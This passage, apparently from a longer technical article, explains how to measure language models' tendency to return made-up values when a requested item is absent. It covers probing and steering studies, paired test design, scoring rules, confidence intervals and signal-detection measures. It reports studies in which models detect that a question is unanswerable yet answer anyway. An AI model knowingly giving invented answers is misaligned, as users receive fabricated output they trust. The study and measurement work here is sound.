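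They found a second sign in the *beam*, a short list of the most probable outputs that some decoding software keeps while it builds a response. The software normally returns only the top output. Even when that output was made up, the list often contained an admission that the question had no answer. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD 2.0, with a list of three outputs, treating an admission anywhere in the list as the model's answer raised F1 from 50.1 to 65.4. Scores on answerable questions did not change, so the admissions rarely appeared where they would have been wrong.

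In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) used all of a model's layers to detect unanswerable questions, without training a classifier. At each layer, they measured how much adding the passage reduced the model's uncertainty about the words of the question. The sum of these reductions over all layers is the *layer-wise usable information*. In tests with Llama 3 and Phi-3 models, this sum separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than several established measures of uncertainty. Single layers were unreliable, because a clear difference at one layer could fade at later ones.

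Kim and colleagues report 74.8% accuracy on SQuAD, compared with 51.8% for a last-layer classifier like the one in the 2023 study. The second figure is probably too low. In the same comparison, a first-layer classifier scored 26.1%, far worse than a coin toss, which suggests a problem with the set-up. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports 85–90% on SQuAD for linear classifiers on another model, Gemma 2.

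A passage makes a question easier to predict when the two share a topic, so a low sum on the layer-wise measure may only reflect a loose match between the texts. Classifiers can rely on similar shortcuts. Heindrich and colleagues trained one on SQuAD that recognised equations with an unknown variable but did badly on questions that depended on recognising a celebrity's name.

### Whether the model uses the information

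A successful classifier shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but the model's output may not depend on it. To test this, Slobodkin and colleagues edited Flan-UL2's last hidden state so that no linear classifier could recover whether a question was answerable. The F1 of the model's own outputs fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the information does affect the output. But the share of answerable questions the model answered exactly right also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the edit also did some damage elsewhere. And because the last layer determines the next word, a classifier there may partly detect that the model is about to write "unanswerable". Erasing that signal would make the word less likely.

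Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, intervened near the middle of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B instead. They subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. The result is a list of numbers called a *direction*. Adding it to the models' hidden states made them abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%.

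The direction clearly affects whether a model abstains, but abstention rose almost equally whether or not the passage had the answer, so it mostly changes response bias. This is partly because Lavi and colleagues chose, out of many candidates, the direction that most increased the probability of the first token of "unanswerable".

The direction also detected unanswerable questions well. On datasets it wasn't derived from, its recall for these questions fell by 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier, although it worked best with a new threshold for each dataset. Lavi and colleagues read 100 of its errors and attributed 26 to wrong dataset labels.

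One direction probably doesn't cover every kind of absence. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) adjusted a few internal signals linked to answering and abstaining in LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. They counted a pair of questions as correct only if the model answered the original and abstained on an unanswerable version. When the question didn't fit the image, the share of correct pairs rose from 53.4% to 57.6%. When the only fault was that the right option was missing from the list, the share rose from 24.6% to 30.2%, but the simpler method of rejecting low-probability answers reached 41.3%. The missing-option case is closer to relation extraction, where the true relation may not be on the list.

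### A "can't answer" default that familiar names suppress

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a possible mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They split the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to correspond to one concept, and traced how the features affected one another. They gave the model an unfamiliar name, asking which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features, which seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked something, produced this reply. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed the default and the model answered "Basketball". Artificially strengthening the familiar-name features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport.

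The mechanism may also explain some ordinary errors. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, and substantially weakening them made the model decline to answer. The familiar name had apparently suppressed the default refusal even though the model lacked the correct answer.

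These findings concern recall from memory and may not apply to reading a text. Whether an email contains a deadline doesn't depend on how well the model knows the sender. A date in the header could suppress a default null the way Jordan's name suppressed the apology, but the Anthropic work didn't test extraction.

The account is incomplete even for recall. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their usual levels to get interesting effects, and strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested similar features that Ferrando (2024) and three co-authors had identified. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening an unknown-name feature to an extreme level raised abstention on questions about unfamiliar subjects from 33.0% to 79.0%. Setting it to a high value within its natural range raised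 abstention by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. So a feature can greatly increase abstention at extreme settings and still play little part in normal behaviour.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a linear classifier perfectly separated made-up names from real ones from the fifth layer onwards, but strengthening the signal it used made fabrication worse. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that copies the name from the prompt and overwhelms the signal. This mismatch between detection and control existed before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning can't have created it.

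### When the most probable output is an empty string

One result seems to contradict the idea that models lean towards returning something. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find the most probable output of several models. For the base LLaMA 7B model, without instruction tuning, that output was an empty string for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For a Chinese–English translation model, the figure was 57.7%.

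The most probable output can still be rare. For example, if a model gives the empty string a probability of 0.01 and 10,000 non-empty outputs share the remaining 0.99 equally, the empty string is the most probable output but has only a 1% chance of being sampled.

1. Each non-empty output has a probability of 0.99/10,000 = 0.000099.
2. The empty string is 0.01/0.000099, or about 101, times as probable as any one of them, so it is the most probable output.
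3. A program that samples outputs according to their probabilities still returns the empty string only once in 100 draws on average, and returns some text the other 99 times.

Picking the most probable token at each step usually wouldn't produce the empty string either. Ending the text immediately has a probability of 0.01, while thousands of other outputs may begin with the same common word, which can make that word a more probable first token.

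The effect depends on a prompt having many acceptable outputs. Yoshida and colleagues found that when LLaMA's most likely output wasn't empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer. Extraction requests are more like those prompts. If one date has a probability of 0.3, an empty string with a probability of 0.01 isn't the most likely output. Their prompts were also general instructions without a text to read, so the 70.7% isn't an estimate for extraction.

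Tuning also changes this figure. It was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA tuned on examples that always contained a full response. This fits the idea that tuning a model on examples without empty answers makes empty outputs less likely.

A string with no characters is not an explicit null. For 46 of the prompts, Alpaca's most probable output was a written marker meaning "no output", which is closer to an empty answer than an empty string is.

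### Separating "did not notice" from "noticed and answered anyway"

Some of the most direct evidence for the second explanation comes from a study of math problems, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It tested five reasoning models on unsolvable problems, such as ones with a missing condition. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem had no solution, but in the main test they did so only 17–54% of the time. Yet by the end of the reasoning, a linear classifier could tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy for most of the models.

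The researchers also interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had been repeating its reasoning, it then abstained at some point. The models could often also explain what was wrong with the problem, but that is weaker evidence, because the researchers had asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

Models may also detect absence to varying degrees. When interrupted, the models were less confident in "I don't know" on problems where they failed to abstain than on those where they correctly abstained. Slobodkin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in plots of the hidden states, where the unanswerable questions that models answered lay between the answerable questions and the correct abstentions. A model may therefore have some evidence that an item is absent, but not enough to produce an empty answer.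 In extraction, if a model mentions the shortfall in its reasoning before padding a list, that suggests stronger detection, whereas a null option left unused under constrained decoding fits either explanation.

An experiment to settle the question for extraction would need pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they contain the item, such as the budget email with and without a sentence that sets a deadline.

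1. **The signal tracks absence.** A classifier trained on other documents and other kinds of item should detect that the deadline is missing before the model begins its output. Some training prompts should require a word other than "null" when the item is absent, so that the classifier can't simply detect the coming null.
2. **The signal is present in the errors.** The important cases are the emails without a deadline for which the model returned a date. If their signal looks like that of emails with a deadline, the model probably did not detect the absence. If it looks like that of emails for which the model correctly returned null, the model had the information and answered anyway.
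3. **The output depends on the signal.** Copying the signal at its natural strength from an email without a deadline into its partner should make null more likely, and copying in the other direction should make it less likely.
4. **The request can override the signal.** If adding a null option to the prompt lowers the false-positive rate while the signal stays the same, the original errors did not come from a failure to detect the absence.

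The third step needs both kinds of copying. Che and Li tried both on prompts about known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying a direction from the unknown-name prompts into the known-name prompts reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention, but copying it the other way removed only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. Trying only one kind would have led to opposite conclusions about the two models.

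A negative result in the second step would also be less conclusive than a positive one, because a model may store the information in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

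## How to build a test and compute the tendency

Someone without access to a model's hidden states can still use pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they contain the requested item. Ordinary prompts are enough to measure how often the model returns a value when the item is present and how often it does when the item is absent. The procedure below uses deadlines in emails, but it works for any item that a document can lack.

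### Building the inputs

The test starts with a written rule for what counts as a deadline, including borderline phrases such as "ideally before the board meets". Each test pair consists of an email that states exactly one deadline and a copy without it. Deleting the sentence that states the deadline isn't always enough, because the subject line may say "due Friday" or a later sentence may mention "that date". Someone who hasn't seen the original should therefore read each copy and look for a deadline. Deleting an unrelated sentence from the version that keeps its deadline makes the two versions similar in length.

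Pairs also stop a model from guessing by topic, since each topic appears equally often with and without a deadline. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a similar principle in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* to build 1,880 yes/no questions about whether a tool makes sense in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A classifier that saw only the wording did no better than chance on situations with unfamiliar tools, so the wording contained no obvious clue to the answer.

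Their pairs can also distinguish between two models that always answer yes. One gives "yes" the same score in both rooms, so the state of the room doesn't affect its score, while the other gives "yes" a higher score in the dry room, so it has some sensitivity and a strong response bias. The email pairs allow the same comparison if the service provides token probabilities. A model may return a date for both versions and still give null a higher probability for the version without the deadline.

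The closest published example is Usman's set of support tickets, run with and without a transcript. Those tickets include a note that something is missing, which a deletion test should leave out. Usman's social-media posts also have a control version with three replies that agree with one another. This version contains a concrete answer, so a model that declines too readily fails the control.

Deleting the deadline from an email may leave hints of it in the rest of the text, because the writer had a deadline in mind. The test therefore also needs other kinds of input that lack the requested item.

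| Input | Example | What a returned date suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Item deleted | The same email without its deadline | The surrounding text was enough to prompt a value |
| Near miss | An email that gives only a meeting date | The model confused two kinds of date, or leans towards answering |
| Unrelated document | A soup recipe | Misreading is an unlikely cause |
| Content-free input | The text "N/A" in place of the email | The request alone produced the value |

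Near misses matter because a model can pass an easy test without reading closely. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which introduced the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0, made this point about earlier benchmarks, whose automatically generated unanswerable questions were easy for systems to spot. For SQuAD 2.0, paid workers wrote more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that resembled answerable ones, with a plausible wrong answer in the passage. The false-positive rate should be calculated separately for each kind of absent-item input, because an overall average would hide this difference in difficulty.

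The content-free input comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), in which Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, such as one for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with "N/A" in place of the review. Neither label fits "N/A", so any preference for one of them must come from the prompt or the model. Rescaling the probabilities so that the labels were equally likely for "N/A" raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

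That correction doesn't carry over directly to extraction, where the right answer for an "N/A" input is null. Making null and a date equally probable would leave much of the bias in place. The content-free input is useful as a test, because any date returned for it is filler. A null answer proves less, since the model may return it only because the document is obviously missing. Usman's posts avoid this weakness because they look complete apart from the missing replies.

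### Choosing the prompts

Every input should go through every prompt, so that comparisons between prompts use the same emails.

| Condition | Request |
|---|---|
| No mention of absence | "Extract the deadline." |
| "If any" | "Extract the deadline, if any." |
| Null option | "Extract the deadline. Return null if the email states no deadline." |
| Required field | "Extract the deadline.", with a schema that accepts only a date |

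Running the first two requests with a schema that accepts either a date or null comes closer to isolating the effect of presupposition, because both requests then have the same null option. The phrase "if any" might still draw attention to that option. Results for the required field need a separate column, since a model can avoid a false date there only by breaking the format.

Each condition should have several phrasings, because an effect seen with only one could come from its particular wording. Barali and Paudel used five wordings for each way of stating a count in prose. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, should also stay the same throughout. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) varied the temperature for three small models answering factual questions, and both measured sensitivity and response bias changed.

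### Deciding how to score the outputs

A researcher who chooses the scoring rules after seeing the outputs can raise or lower the false-positive rate. The following rules would suit the deadline test.

| Output | Score |
|---|---|
| Null, an empty list, "none", "N/A" or "not stated" | Empty answer |
| A sentence saying that the email sets no deadline | Empty answer, plus a format error if the program needs JSON |
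| A date with a note that it is a guess | Value |
| JSON without the deadline field | Missing field, in a separate count |
| "I can't help with that" | Refusal, in a separate count |
| Text that breaks off or that the program can't read | Unreadable, in a separate count |

The two benchmarks called *ExtractBench* handle missing fields differently. In Contextual AI's benchmark, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (February 2026) distinguish a value, an explicit null and a field left out of the output. But they don't publish separate rates for omissions and invented values, so their results can't show how strong the tendency is.

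The other *ExtractBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, treats a missing field as null. This suits a program that handles both the same way, but it gives a model credit for leaving out any field that should be blank. Counting missing fields separately from nulls is better for measuring the tendency, because a missing field may mean that the model never dealt with the question.

Unreadable outputs can distort the results even more. Ferguson and colleagues asked six commercial models to fill in schemas from 35 long or complex documents, and only 51% of the outputs were valid. The models got 4.6% of the fields right if an invalid output counts as a failure on every field, and 72.9% right among valid outputs alone. The first figure mostly reflects formatting, and the second covers mainly the easier documents. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on valid outputs, but ten of its 13 were for credit agreements,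 where models generally did best. Turning on the providers' schema enforcement reduced the share of valid outputs to 37%, partly because the services rejected some schemas.

If some outputs are unreadable, it helps to calculate the false-positive rate twice, first counting those outputs as empty and then counting them as dates. Suppose a model returns 15 dates, 42 nulls and three unreadable outputs for 60 emails without a deadline. The rate is 25% by the first count and 30% by the second. If the range is too wide to be useful, the output format needs fixing before the test can measure the tendency well.

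The program that reads the outputs also needs fixed rules. Barali and Paudel's program first tried to parse each output as strict JSON. If that failed, it looked for JSON in a code block, then an object containing the list, then a bare list, and finally a list that broke off early. They developed their rules for placeholders on reserve documents and froze them before the main run. For their five main comparisons, they used Holm's method, which sets a stricter standard when a study makes several comparisons.

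### How many emails the test needs

With 15 false positives among 60 emails, the measured rate is 25%, but another 60 emails could easily give a different rate. Wilson's formula, which Usman also used, gives a 95% confidence interval. Let p be the measured rate, n the number of emails without a deadline, and k = 1.96.

1. The centre of the interval is (p + k²/2n)/(1 + k²/n). With p = 0.25 and n = 60, this is 0.265.
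2. The margin on each side is k√(p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n²)/(1 + k²/n), which is 0.107.
3. The interval therefore runs from about 16% to 37%.

To get the margin down to 5 percentage points, the test would need about 290 emails without a deadline, or about 385 if the rate were near 50%. Finding no false positives in 60 emails is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, and finding none in 300 is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.3%.

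Comparing two prompts takes fewer emails if you run both on the same ones. Suppose adding a null option to the prompt turns 30 false positives into nulls across 200 emails, and six correct nulls into false positives. The false-positive rate falls by 12 points, with an interval of about 6 to 18 points. If you had run the prompts on different sets of 200 emails and found false-positive rates of 25% and 13%, the interval would be about 4 to 20 points.

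These formulas treat every email as independent, which is too optimistic when many come from the same person or template. Ten runs of one email also shouldn't be counted as ten emails. Barali and Paudel accounted for this kind of grouping by drawing 10,000 random samples of whole groups, such as all the extracts from one meeting, and checking how much the result varied.

### How F1 can hide false positives

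Suppose 20 of 100 documents contain one item each. Model A finds all 20 and returns a false item for each of the other 80. Model B finds 18 and returns nothing else. Most users would prefer B, but some ways of calculating F1 give A the higher score.

| Way of calculating F1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the items from the 20 documents that contain one | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Pool the items from all 100 documents | 0.33 | 0.95 |
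| Average over documents, scoring a correct empty list as 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Average over documents, scoring a correct empty list as 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average over documents, skipping correct empty lists | 0.20 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the test leaves out the 80 documents where A goes wrong, so A looks perfect. In the second row, A's precision is 20 out of 100 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.33.

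The last three rows differ because F1 is undefined when both the gold list and the model's list are empty. Precision and recall are then both zero divided by zero, so the scoring program has to substitute a value. If it uses 0, as some software does by default, B gets no credit for its 80 correct empty answers and scores slightly below A.

SQuAD 2.0 gives a correct empty answer a score of 1, the sensible choice if F1 is averaged over documents. Zhang and colleagues' *ExtractBench* counts a correct null in a single field as correct, but a correct empty list adds nothing to the score. A model that correctly returns nothing can therefore get credit in one field of a document but not in another.

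Other benchmarks contain no inputs where the requested item is absent. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on text, scanned pages and meeting transcripts, and the answers are always in the supplied text. Its main measure is the share of gold values that the output reproduces exactly. This is a reasonable test of extraction accuracy, but a high score doesn't show what models do when there is no value to extract.

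### Separating sensitivity from response bias

The false-positive rate and the miss rate measure the errors a user will see, but neither separates poor detection from a tendency to answer. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, can separate the two. It assumes that each email gives the model some amount of evidence for a deadline, and that the model returns a value when the evidence passes a threshold.

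Let H be one minus the miss rate, and F the false-positive rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.95) = 1.64 and z(0.05) = −1.64. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the two formulas:

- Sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

A d' of 0 means the model doesn't distinguish presence from absence. A negative c means it leans towards returning a value, and a positive c means it leans towards an empty answer.

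The model that returned a date for 38 of 40 emails with a deadline and for 15 of 60 without one has H = 0.95 and F = 0.25, so d' = 1.64 + 0.67 = 2.3 and c = −(1.64 − 0.67)/2 = −0.5. If the same model, asked only whether each email states a deadline, answered yes for 38 of the 40 and 3 of the 60, its d' would be 3.3 and its c would be 0.

The difference in c, here about 0.5, is one measure of the non-empty-output tendency. It shows how much more biased the model is towards answering when the prompt asks for the deadline itself. The drop in d' suggests that the extraction prompt also made the model worse at separating the two kinds of email. These figures are rough because there are so few emails, and the 95% interval for the extraction prompt's c runs from about −0.9 to −0.1.

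The yes/no question can itself introduce bias. Dong and colleagues also asked their questions in reverse, so that "no" meant using the tool. For four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to use tools was a preference for the word "no". A deadline test could likewise ask whether the email lacks a deadline half of the time.

*ContractEval*, a contract benchmark by Liu and colleagues, reports miss rates, and false-positive rates can be calculated from its F1 and F2 scores. The d' and c values below are calculated from those rates and don't appear in the paper.

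| Model | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 49% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 20% | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 20% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.2% | 6% | 2.2 | +0.4 |

Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen are about equally good at telling whether a clause is there, but they differ greatly in how readily they return text. Llama doesn't favor either returning text or giving an empty answer, but it is worse than the other three at telling whether a clause is there.

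The best value of c depends on how bad each kind of error is. In 1,000 contract-question pairs, Gemini would make about 340 errors about whether a clause is there, GPT-4.1 about 165 and Qwen about 120. If a miss were ten times as bad as a false positive, the totals would be equivalent to about 370, 355 and 785 false positives respectively, and GPT-4.1 would narrowly have the lowest total.

H counts any returned text as a hit, even the wrong clause, so a high d' doesn't mean the extracted values are right.

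### Limits of d' and c

A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z. The log-linear correction, a common solution, adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false positives, and 1 to each of the two totals. But a few misses can still change the result a lot. Gemma 3 4B missed none of the roughly 1,240 clauses in *ContractEval* and returned text for 85% of the pairs without a clause. With the correction, its d' is 2.3, the same as GPT-4.1's. Two misses would lower Gemma's d' to about 1.8.

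The formulas also assume that the evidence follows a normal curve and varies equally for inputs with and without the item. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that you can't test this with yes/no data. Cacioli tested it for factual questions using the probabilities that models assigned to their answers, and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. The ratio of the two spreads, s, was between 0.52 and 0.84, whereas equal spreads would give 1.

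Nobody seems to have measured s for extraction, but its value could change the comparison above. When the spreads are unequal, the corresponding measure of sensitivity is √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]. If s were 0.6, sensitivity would be 2.8 for Gemini, 2.4 for GPT-4.1 and 1.9 for Qwen. The finding that the three models are equally sensitive therefore depends on assuming equal spreads, but their large differences in readiness to answer are visible in the raw rates.

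A researcher could estimate s by getting the same model to answer more and less readily. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can recognise AI-written text, suggests a method. It added a sentence to the prompt saying that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI, which should change the response bias without changing sensitivity. In a deadline test, the same three percentages would give three pairs of H and F. The researcher could then plot z(H) against z(F) and use the slope of the line through the points as an estimate of s.

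Changes to the prompt may well affect bias more than sensitivity. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. After allowing for other factors, the kind of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in bias (c) but only 8% of the variation in sensitivity (d'). Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The study tested refusals rather than extraction, and the three commercial models received only 28–30 requests each, but it is still a good reason to check whether a null option that lowers the false-positive rate also raises the miss rate.

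Values of c from different tests aren't comparable. Replacing the recipes in the deadline test with near misses would raise F and lower c for the same model. Dong and colleagues make the same point about tool-use benchmarks. Within one benchmark, they found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal accuracy, but gemma-2-9b seldom called a tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called one in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

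### From the test to real use

A test can contain equal numbers of emails with and without a deadline, which gives good estimates of both H and F. Real inboxes are rarely so balanced. If a fraction π of emails contain a deadline, the share of returned values that come from those emails is πH/(πH + (1 − π)F). The table gives this share for a model with H = 0.9 and F = 0.35.

| Prevalence | Values from 1,000 inputs, item present | Values from 1,000 inputs, item absent | Share from inputs with the item |
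|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 175 | 72% |
| 20% | 180 | 280 | 39% |
| 5% | 45 | about 333 | 12% |
| 1% | 9 | about 347 | 3% |

At 5% prevalence, about seven of every eight values the model returns are false positives, and some of the others may also be wrong. For half of the returned values to come from emails with a deadline, F would have to fall to 4.7%. The calculation also assumes that near misses are as common in real use as in the test, which is worth checking on a sample of real emails before relying on the result.

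One way to lower F is to set a stricter threshold for returning a value. SQuAD 2.0 encouraged this by having systems estimate how likely a question was to be unanswerable and give an empty answer if the estimate passed a set threshold. The clause finder that Tekin tested works similarly. A stricter threshold also lowers H, so it changes c without making the system better at detection.

The threshold has to come from documents outside the test, or the result will look too good. Even then, it may not transfer well. Tekin's thresholds, for example, fell short of their 90% target on the test contracts.

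Prompted models have no such setting, but Dong and colleagues created something similar by adding a direction to the models' hidden states. On a test of tool use, this increased Mistral-24B's rate of calling a tool from 37% to 55% and moved its c from +0.39 to −0.13. They then trained models to imitate the adjusted versions, which changed response bias without significantly changing sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had acted too rarely and fell for those that had acted too often. An extraction model that returns too many values would need the opposite adjustment, towards null.
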